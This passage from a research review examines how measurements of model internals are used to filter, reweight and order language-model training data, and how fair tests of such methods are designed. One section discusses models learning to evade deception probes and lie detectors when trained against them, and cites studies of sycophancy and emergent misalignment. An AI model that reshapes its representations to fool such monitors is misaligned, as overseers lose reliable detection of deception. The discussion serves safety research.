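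| Refusal of harmful requests | Reward shaping | Rose most consistently | Fewer needless refusals, most accuracy gains kept |
| General sycophancy | None | Stayed near its earlier level | Strong shaping lowered accuracy |
| Playfulness | Reward shaping | Rose steadily | Accuracy fell roughly in proportion |

The results for refusal covered four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Removing data was less effective than reward shaping because it can only stop the model from learning to comply, while reward shaping can also teach it to refuse more than the data would.

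The formatting results show that targeting one trait can easily change others. For example, when the researchers targeted only bold type, the model often also used fewer tables and emoji, because many of the measurements responded to decorated text in general. Sparse autoencoder features were more selective, but they reduced the targeted trait less.

### Traits that filtering does not remove

Rosser and Lee report the clearest failure in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They fine-tuned the midtrained Olmo 3 model on 25,000 examples using LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. They chose seven behaviours that became more common after fine-tuning, including presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the examples with probes, activations, influence functions and a language model, removed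 the top 10% or 25%, and retrained.

For most of the behaviours, removing the selected examples did no better than removing random ones. Only about 50 of the 25,000 examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing 2,500 examples chosen for this trait did not make the model use the phrase less. Deleting every bold marker from the data did not reduce the model's use of bold type either. Filtering with one probe did seem to suppress references to ethical theories, but the resulting model had barely learned to act as an assistant and scored low on every other behaviour too.

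The methods themselves were not at fault. Rosser and Lee also tried them on a mixture of 6,000 harmless conversations and 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice, which causes emergent misalignment. Each method removed half the data:

| Method of choosing what to remove | Financial examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
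| Influence functions | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language model | 5,837 | 0.00% |

Here the language model beat the probe, the opposite of the OLMo 2 result. Reckless advice is easy to recognise by reading it, so an internal measurement adds less.

Rosser and Lee think most of the behaviours were already in the model before fine-tuning, as parts of an assistant character that almost any chat data can bring out. When they trained on coding problems alone, most of the behaviours still appeared, but refusal did not. Refusal was also the only behaviour that filtering clearly reduced. It returned when they mixed the coding problems with the examples that ranked highest for refusal, so those examples seem to teach it.

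This would also explain why Bhalla and colleagues could reduce bold type but Rosser and Lee could not. In the first case, preference tuning had made an existing assistant use more formatting, and removing the relevant tokens returned the rate to its earlier level. Screening the data for one stage of training can prevent behavior that stage would add, but it has little effect on behavior the model already had.

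Sycophancy seems to arise mostly before preference tuning. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured it at successive stages of three open models on three benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference tuning. Preference tuning raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. They also projected the training data onto a sycophancy direction and identified the four highest-scoring datasets in the supervised stage, but they did not retrain any model without them. Some of the sycophancy may arise even earlier, since *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that persona vectors change most in early pretraining and keep developing after that.

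### When the measurement becomes the target

All these methods use internal measurements to choose training data. Many researchers also hope to use such measurements to audit finished models, for instance to detect deception that a model's answers do not reveal. The first use may undermine the second. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever a probe detects deception. Training can lower the penalty by making the model honest, or by changing how it represents deception so that the probe no longer detects it. The probe's reading falls in both cases, so the developer cannot tell from it which has happened.

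Some researchers call training on interpretability signals "the most forbidden technique". The argument became heated in February 2026, after Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposed using interpretability to control what a model learns from each example. Satya Benson replied in *Goodfire and training on interpretability* that optimisation pressure on any interpretability technique eventually degrades it. He was unsure whether Goodfire's proposal to choose among the parts of a weight update would avoid this.

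Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, defended this research in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*. He argued that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and that whether internal measurements are especially fragile is an empirical question. He also doubted that these measurements were reliable enough yet for auditing to depend on them.

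Nanda argued mainly that an intervention has to be very robust if the model can do well on its task only by defeating it, but that if another good solution leaves the intervention intact, the intervention only has to make that solution the easier one. He was more worried about probes that developers retrain every hundred steps or so, because the model might stop representing the trait in any form a probe can find. If the probe is frozen, researchers could probably train a new one afterward.

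Critics in the discussion replied that auditing needs at least one detector that has never been used in training. They also feared that developers would adopt a useful method by default and wait for others to prove that it hides bad behaviour.

### Whether changing the data avoids the problem

Filtering puts much less direct pressure on the measurement. The developer scores the examples once, usually with a model that has not yet trained on them, and then trains as usual. The loss does not include the measurement, so training does not reward the model for hiding a trait from it.

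Filtering can still make a measurement less reliable, because it leaves behind whatever the measurement misses. For example, a dataset might contain 900 examples of open flattery and 100 of a subtler kind, such as accepting a false premise. A screen that catches 90% of the open examples and 10% of the subtle ones leaves 90 of each. The total falls by 82%, but the subtle kind now makes up half of it instead of a tenth. A model trained on the remaining data would probably flatter less, but the same vector would miss a larger share of its flattery. The vector filter's failure on mathematical mistakes shows that a vector can miss some kinds of bad data.

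Repeated screening adds to the risk. A developer who tries many versions of a dataset and keeps the one whose trained model has the lowest reading is optimising the measurement, though in far fewer steps than gradient descent would take.

The evidence so far is indirect. Bhalla and colleagues tested how strongly a refusal vector could steer their models after training. The vector lost some of its effect in models trained with it added to activations on the preferred answers. A vector recalculated from the finished model was also weaker than expected, though by less. They suggest that the model learned to counteract the intervention because the data trained it toward the opposite behavior. The vector steered better after filtering and reward shaping, which supports the distinction between changing the data and changing activations. But the experiment tested only steering, and a direction that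 steers less well may still be a good detector.

Some results suggest that even direct rewards can be safe under the right conditions. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes to reward a model for correcting hallucinations. According to Goodfire, training against a probe teaches the model to fool it, but running the probe on a frozen copy of the model avoided this. The probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model after billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and hallucination may be an easier case than deliberate deception. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that using a lie detector to guide preference learning can make a model either more honest or better at evading the detector. The detector relied partly on superficial cues, and the researchers could mislead it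 with an answer written by hand.

Goodfire suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and auditing with another. This helps only if training with the first set does not make the second less reliable, which Nanda lists as an open question. A developer could test this for filtered data by leaving one detector and one set of behavioural tests out of data selection. After retraining, the developer would compare the original vector, a newly extracted one and the reserved detector on the same answers. If the original vector's readings had fallen much more than the trait had in the behavioural tests, the screen would have removed mainly the forms of the trait it could detect.

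## How often these prescriptions are tested, and against what

Researchers have used observations of model internals to derive at least 18 changes to training data or its schedule. They tested most of these changes by retraining a model and measuring its behaviour. But fewer than half of the 18 have a full random control, and no outside group appears to have fully replicated a result in a larger model.

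### What a fair test requires

A convincing test would meet six conditions:

1. The researchers say beforehand which mechanism and which behaviour should change, and in which direction.
2. A control model trains with the same amount of data added, removed or moved, but chosen at random.
3. All the models use the same amount of compute.
4. Each condition has several runs with different random seeds.
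5. The outcome includes the model's behaviour as well as the internal measurement.
6. Another group repeats the result in a larger model.

Genuine predictions are rare in this field. Nearly all the evidence that internal changes precede behavioural ones is retrospective, as Barez and colleagues point out. Researchers study the finished mechanism, design a measure of it, and apply that measure to saved checkpoints. A measure designed this way can fit the original run but fail to predict anything in a new one.

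Comparisons at equal compute should count the compute used for the measurement. The compute Wang and Murfet used to estimate susceptibilities would have been enough to try hundreds of other datasets and keep the best.

Forking a training run makes several of these conditions easier to meet. Researchers start two or more continuations from one checkpoint and change a single factor, so differences in earlier training cannot explain the result. But the fork has to come early enough. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which continuations from early checkpoints could reach quite different solutions, while those from later checkpoints reached closely connected ones. A late fork may therefore show no effect only because the outcome was already settled.

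The behavioural tests should also cover what the model does with the data that is not deleted. In one study that Barez and colleagues cite, deleting some people's personal information could make a model memorise more of the remaining information.

### How the prescriptions compare

The 18 prescriptions in the table came from a literature search, so the counts may be incomplete. To count under "Prediction", a prescription needs only an expected direction that followed from the measurement or the account of the mechanism, not a dated public forecast. "Equal training" means equal numbers of steps, tokens or examples, excluding the resources used for measurement. A dash means unclear.

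| Prescription | Prediction | Random control | Equal training | Runs per condition | Behaviour | Larger repeat by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues: suppress grammar heads early | Partly | No | Yes | 3 | Yes | No |
| Zucchet and colleagues: start with a few people | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | Yes | No |
| Chen, Luo and Pan: duplicate or mask influential samples | Yes | Yes | Yes | — | Partly | Partly |
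| Wang and Murfet: reweight repeated tokens | Yes | No | Yes | 4 | Partly | No |
| Wang and Murfet: swap in chosen bracket strings | Yes | No | Yes | 100 | Yes | No |
| Wang, Donoway and Murfet: reweight preference pairs | Yes | No | Yes | 5 | Yes | No |
| Sabry and Belz: add copy snippets | Yes | Partly | Yes | — | Yes | No |
| Hua and colleagues: repeat documents that need retrieval heads | Partly | No | Yes | 1 | Yes | No |
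| *AIR*: choose worked solutions by the same score | Partly | Yes | Yes | — | Yes | No |
| *CircuitSeer*: choose problems by spread of attention | Partly | Yes | Yes | — | Yes | No |
| Lee, Hong and Lee: generate and order questions using circuits | Yes | Partly | — | Several | Yes | No |
| Li, Chen and colleagues: include some toxic text | Yes | No | No | 2 | Yes | No |
| Bruijns and colleagues: mix tasks unevenly | — | Yes | Yes | Up to 100 | Yes | No |
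| Anthropic: choose chat data by persona vector | Yes | Yes | — | — | Yes | No |
| Kowal and colleagues: keep the 5% ranked safest | Yes | No | No | — | Yes | No |
| Xiao and Aranguri: remove pairs that reward compliance | Yes | Yes | Yes | — | Yes | No |
| Bhalla and colleagues: block unwanted lessons in Dolci | Yes | — | — | — | Yes | No |
| Rosser and Lee: filter out examples of a behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | — | Yes | No |

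Only eight prescriptions had a full random control, and only six clearly had at least three runs per condition. The uneven task mixture is the only one that clearly had both, and its tasks were artificial. The biography warm-up, the selection of documents by retrieval heads and the case for toxic text all rest on one or two runs per condition.

*What Should Data Teach?* comes closest to repeating Chen, Luo and Pan's work at a larger scale. It used influence scores in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but it moved the text to the start of training, whereas they duplicated or masked it.

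Related ideas have not done very well when other groups tested them. Pre-pretraining on matched brackets gave unreliable gains. It is not in the table because its designers chose their languages from formal language theory. Filters for character traits have also had mixed results in models of about the original size. There is little reason to expect the untested entries to do better.

### Proposals nobody has tried

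Several studies of training dynamics imply or recommend a change to the data without training a model on the changed data. Nobody appears to have tried the early synthetic data that Zucchet and colleagues suggest, the literature-first order that Nishida and colleagues' scores imply, the mid-run adjustments that Wang and Murfet plan, or training without the four datasets that Yang, Zehr and colleagues flagged for sycophancy. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues' suspicion about easy text is also untested. Testing it through the data would require holding back the easiest text at first.

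The most ambitious proposal is Barez and colleagues' live monitoring cycle. For it to work, someone would first have to show that the chosen measurement gives a warning during a training run, before the outcome is known.

### Curricula designed without looking inside

A prescription derived from a model's internals has to outperform both shuffled data and orders worked out without those internals, from the text itself or from how well a model predicts it.

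Chobey, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Can training neural language models on a curriculum with developmentally plausible data*, tried such an order for the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on data closer to what a child encounters. They had about 10 million tokens and a model with 125 million parameters. Five small "teacher" networks, each trained on a fifth of the text, rated how hard the remaining sentences were to predict. At step $t$, the main model could draw on the easiest fraction $c(t)$ of the sentences, which grew from $c_0$ to 1 over $T$ steps:

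$$c(t)^p=c_0^p+\left(1-c_0^p\right)\frac{t}{T}.$$

With their settings ($c_0=0.01$ and $p=10$), this fraction reached 63% after only 1% of the $T$ steps, so the curriculum was mild.

Models trained only on the curriculum did worse than models trained for the same number of steps in random order. Adding a few passes in random order afterward gave slightly better grammar scores than random order throughout. The evidence is weak because the teachers hardly agreed on which sentences were difficult, with an average rank correlation of 0.0009 between pairs of teachers. Also, only the random-order models started with a warm-up, a gradual increase in the learning rate.

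Later studies are much larger. *Beyond Random Sampling* covers more than 200 models trained on up to 100 billion tokens, and uses six measures of difficulty. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens and kept the set of texts fixed. They compared random order with sorting the texts by the age at which people learn the words, by word frequency, or by verb variety. They also compared random order with sorting by verb variety in models with 1 billion parameters.

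They used internal measurements to explain the effects of these orders, but not to design the orders. They fitted a statistical model to 14 statistics of the smallest model's weights, taken at successive checkpoints, to divide training into phases. The model went through the same phases under all four orders, which differed mainly in how long each phase lasted. A study that finds a mechanism forming earlier should therefore check whether the model has developed differently or has only gone through the usual phases at a different speed.

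They also measured the gradient noise scale,

$$\mathcal{B}=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{\lVert G\rVert^2},$$

where $G$ is the average gradient and $\Sigma$ describes how much gradients vary between samples. A high value means that individual batches give an unreliable direction for the update. Random order often gave noisier gradients in models with up to 70 million parameters. In models with up to 160 million, it also led to a late change in the output layer that earlier work associates with declining performance. Both differences were small or inconsistent at 410 million parameters.

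Effects on ability were inconsistent. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of question in BLiMP, the grammar benchmark, by about nine percentage points on average, but did not help models with 410 million parameters. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on superlative quantifiers, such as "at most", by about 14 points. Reversing the verb-variety order removed much of its advantage.

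The cause of these effects is hard to identify because sorting the data also changed when the models saw each source. The frequency order, for example, put more GitHub code near the start. Only the two smallest model sizes had three seeds. The orders looked similar up to 60 billion tokens, and the differences in the smaller models appeared only as training continued towards 300 billion. Transplanting an induction circuit gave a large early lead that later nearly vanished. A fair test of a curriculum should therefore compare models at more than one training length.

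### How learning-rate decay hides the benefit of good data

Many curricula put the best data last, when the learning rate is usually lowest. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, used a standard schedule in which the rate fell from $3\times10^{-3}$ to $10^{-5}$. With plain gradient descent, the same gradient would move the weights only 1/300 as far at the end of that schedule as at its peak.

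In one experiment, models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted from lowest to highest quality by an ordinary text classifier. With a constant learning rate, sorting clearly lowered the loss on held-out high-quality text. The advantage shrank with longer decay or a lower final learning rate, and eventually became negligible.

A constant learning rate leaves more noise in the final weights, which Luo and colleagues reduced by averaging the weights of the last six checkpoints. The table gives the average accuracy on eight benchmarks, in percent.

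| Learning rate | Shuffled | Sorted by quality |
|---|---|---|
| Falling smoothly throughout | 49.13 | 49.73 |
| Level, then falling | 50.56 | 50.34 |
| Constant, with checkpoints averaged | 49.94 | 50.95 |

Someone who tested sorting only with the second schedule would conclude that it does not help. With a constant rate and averaging, sorting adds a full point, though the result is only 0.39 points above the best shuffled model. Confirming differences this small requires several seeds, especially since scores on single benchmarks fell by as much as three points. The gain was larger, at 1.20 points, when a small high-quality dataset followed a larger one of ordinary quality. Combining averaging with a milder decay, to about a third of the peak, raised the gain to between 1.6 and 1.7 points.

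*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* gives a more specific rule. In all 19 of its sweeps, the best tested schedule kept the learning rate at its peak when the specialised data entered and lowered it only over the last 10% to 40% of the remaining training time. For the 630-million-parameter model with all its mathematics data in the last tenth of the run, the best decay covered only the last 4% of the run. The same pattern held in a larger model of a different design, and with code instead of mathematics.

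Researchers can also find a good position for the data without examining any circuit. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports that models whose learning rate had fallen steadily to zero had the lowest loss on batches from slightly before the end of training, and suggests that the very end may not be the best place for the best data. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) tested this idea. The researchers ran a finished model over its training batches in their original order and plotted the loss. They then retrained models with the same high-quality data in a different tenth of the run each time. The model did best when the data went where the curve was lowest. With a learning rate that falls in sudden steps, that point can come well before the end.

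The shape of the curve depends mainly on the optimiser's settings, so developers can predict it before training. The researchers also used the method for a model with 3.9 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens. The method is a strong competitor to prescriptions based on circuits, because the researchers make a prediction in advance and check it by retraining.

Small developers have started to use the combination that Luo and colleagues recommend. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a model trained on consumer graphics cards for at most $5,090. Its developers sorted the data in each part of the mixture by quality, then continued training at a constant learning rate and averaged checkpoints.

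The learning rate could also confound tests of prescriptions based on model internals. *What Should Data Teach?*, for example, moved text that builds induction heads to the start of training. If the learning rate fell later in the run, that text also produced larger updates than it would have in its usual place. Moving an equal amount of random text to the start would not fully separate the effect of data order from that of the learning rate, since larger updates may not change the effects of influential and random text equally. A better test would repeat the comparison with at least two learning-rate schedules and tune the schedule separately for each data order.

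### How developers set mixtures now

To choose the pretraining mixture for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained many models with 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens each, using a different mixture for each model, and tested them on a set of tasks. They fitted equations that predict each task's score from the mixture and looked for the mixture with the best predicted average. They also limited how often any source could repeat. In 1-billion-parameter models, the new mixture of web topics improved most tasks but worsened 13 of 54.

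For midtraining, one team tested candidate datasets one at a time. A typical test continued training on 5 billion tokens of the candidate and 5 billion of web text, and compared the result with training on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. They ran 80 such tests for mathematics, then included the most promising datasets in full trial runs of 100 billion tokens. They explain these decisions using task scores and mention no measurements of the models' internals.

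Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, explain the mixing method in more detail. For task $i$ and mixture $p$, they predict the loss on the correct answer as

$$\hat f_i(p)=c_i+\exp(A_i^{\top}p),$$

where $c_i$ and $A_i$ are fitted to the small models' results. They recommend at least $3(m+1)$ small runs for $m$ kinds of text, which is 75 runs for 24 web topics. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that takes about 7% of the compute for training one model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens.

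The small models predicted the ranking of the larger ones well. The rank correlation between the performance of 30-million-parameter and 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same mixtures was 0.896, though with 1-million-parameter models it was only 0.73. The mixture with the best predicted score still did not perform best. Staying closer to the natural proportions of the data worked better, because the predictions contain errors and an exact search tends to pick mixtures whose scores are predicted too high. Searching for data that maximises a head score could fail in the same way.

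In a test that imitated the development of a real model, the set of text types changed five times and ended with 64 types. The best mixture improved results by 12.0% over natural proportions and matched their performance in about a third of the training steps.

Some methods adjust the mixture during the run. Böther, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MIXTERA*, call the usual process of composing mixtures "manual, ad hoc, and error-prone" and present software that can change the proportions as training proceeds. They demonstrate it with Adaptive Data Optimization, which predicts the loss on each kind of text $k$ after $n$ samples as

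$$\hat L_k(n)=\varepsilon_k+\beta_k n^{-\alpha_k}.$$

The algorithm refits this curve during training and favours text on which the loss is falling quickly. It also accounts for how much each kind of text contributes to its own progress. It improved accuracy on HellaSwag, a test about everyday situations, in models with 1.6 and 3.6 billion parameters. The method already uses measurements made during training to adjust the data, but it measures the loss rather than a circuit.

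Large laboratories have disclosed only some of their practice. Elgaar and Amiri note that Meta reported changing Llama 3's data mixture during pretraining. Barez and colleagues report that OpenAI's gpt-oss models are unusually hard to fine-tune for harmful purposes, but that OpenAI has not fully disclosed how it achieved this. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI used measurements of the models' internals.

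Researchers could test an internal measurement within the Olmix procedure with little extra work. They could record head scores or probe results for each of the small models, add them to the prediction, and check whether the rank correlation rises above the 0.896 that task performance already gives. This would show directly whether internal measurements of a small model help to choose data for a larger one. No published study appears to have tried it.
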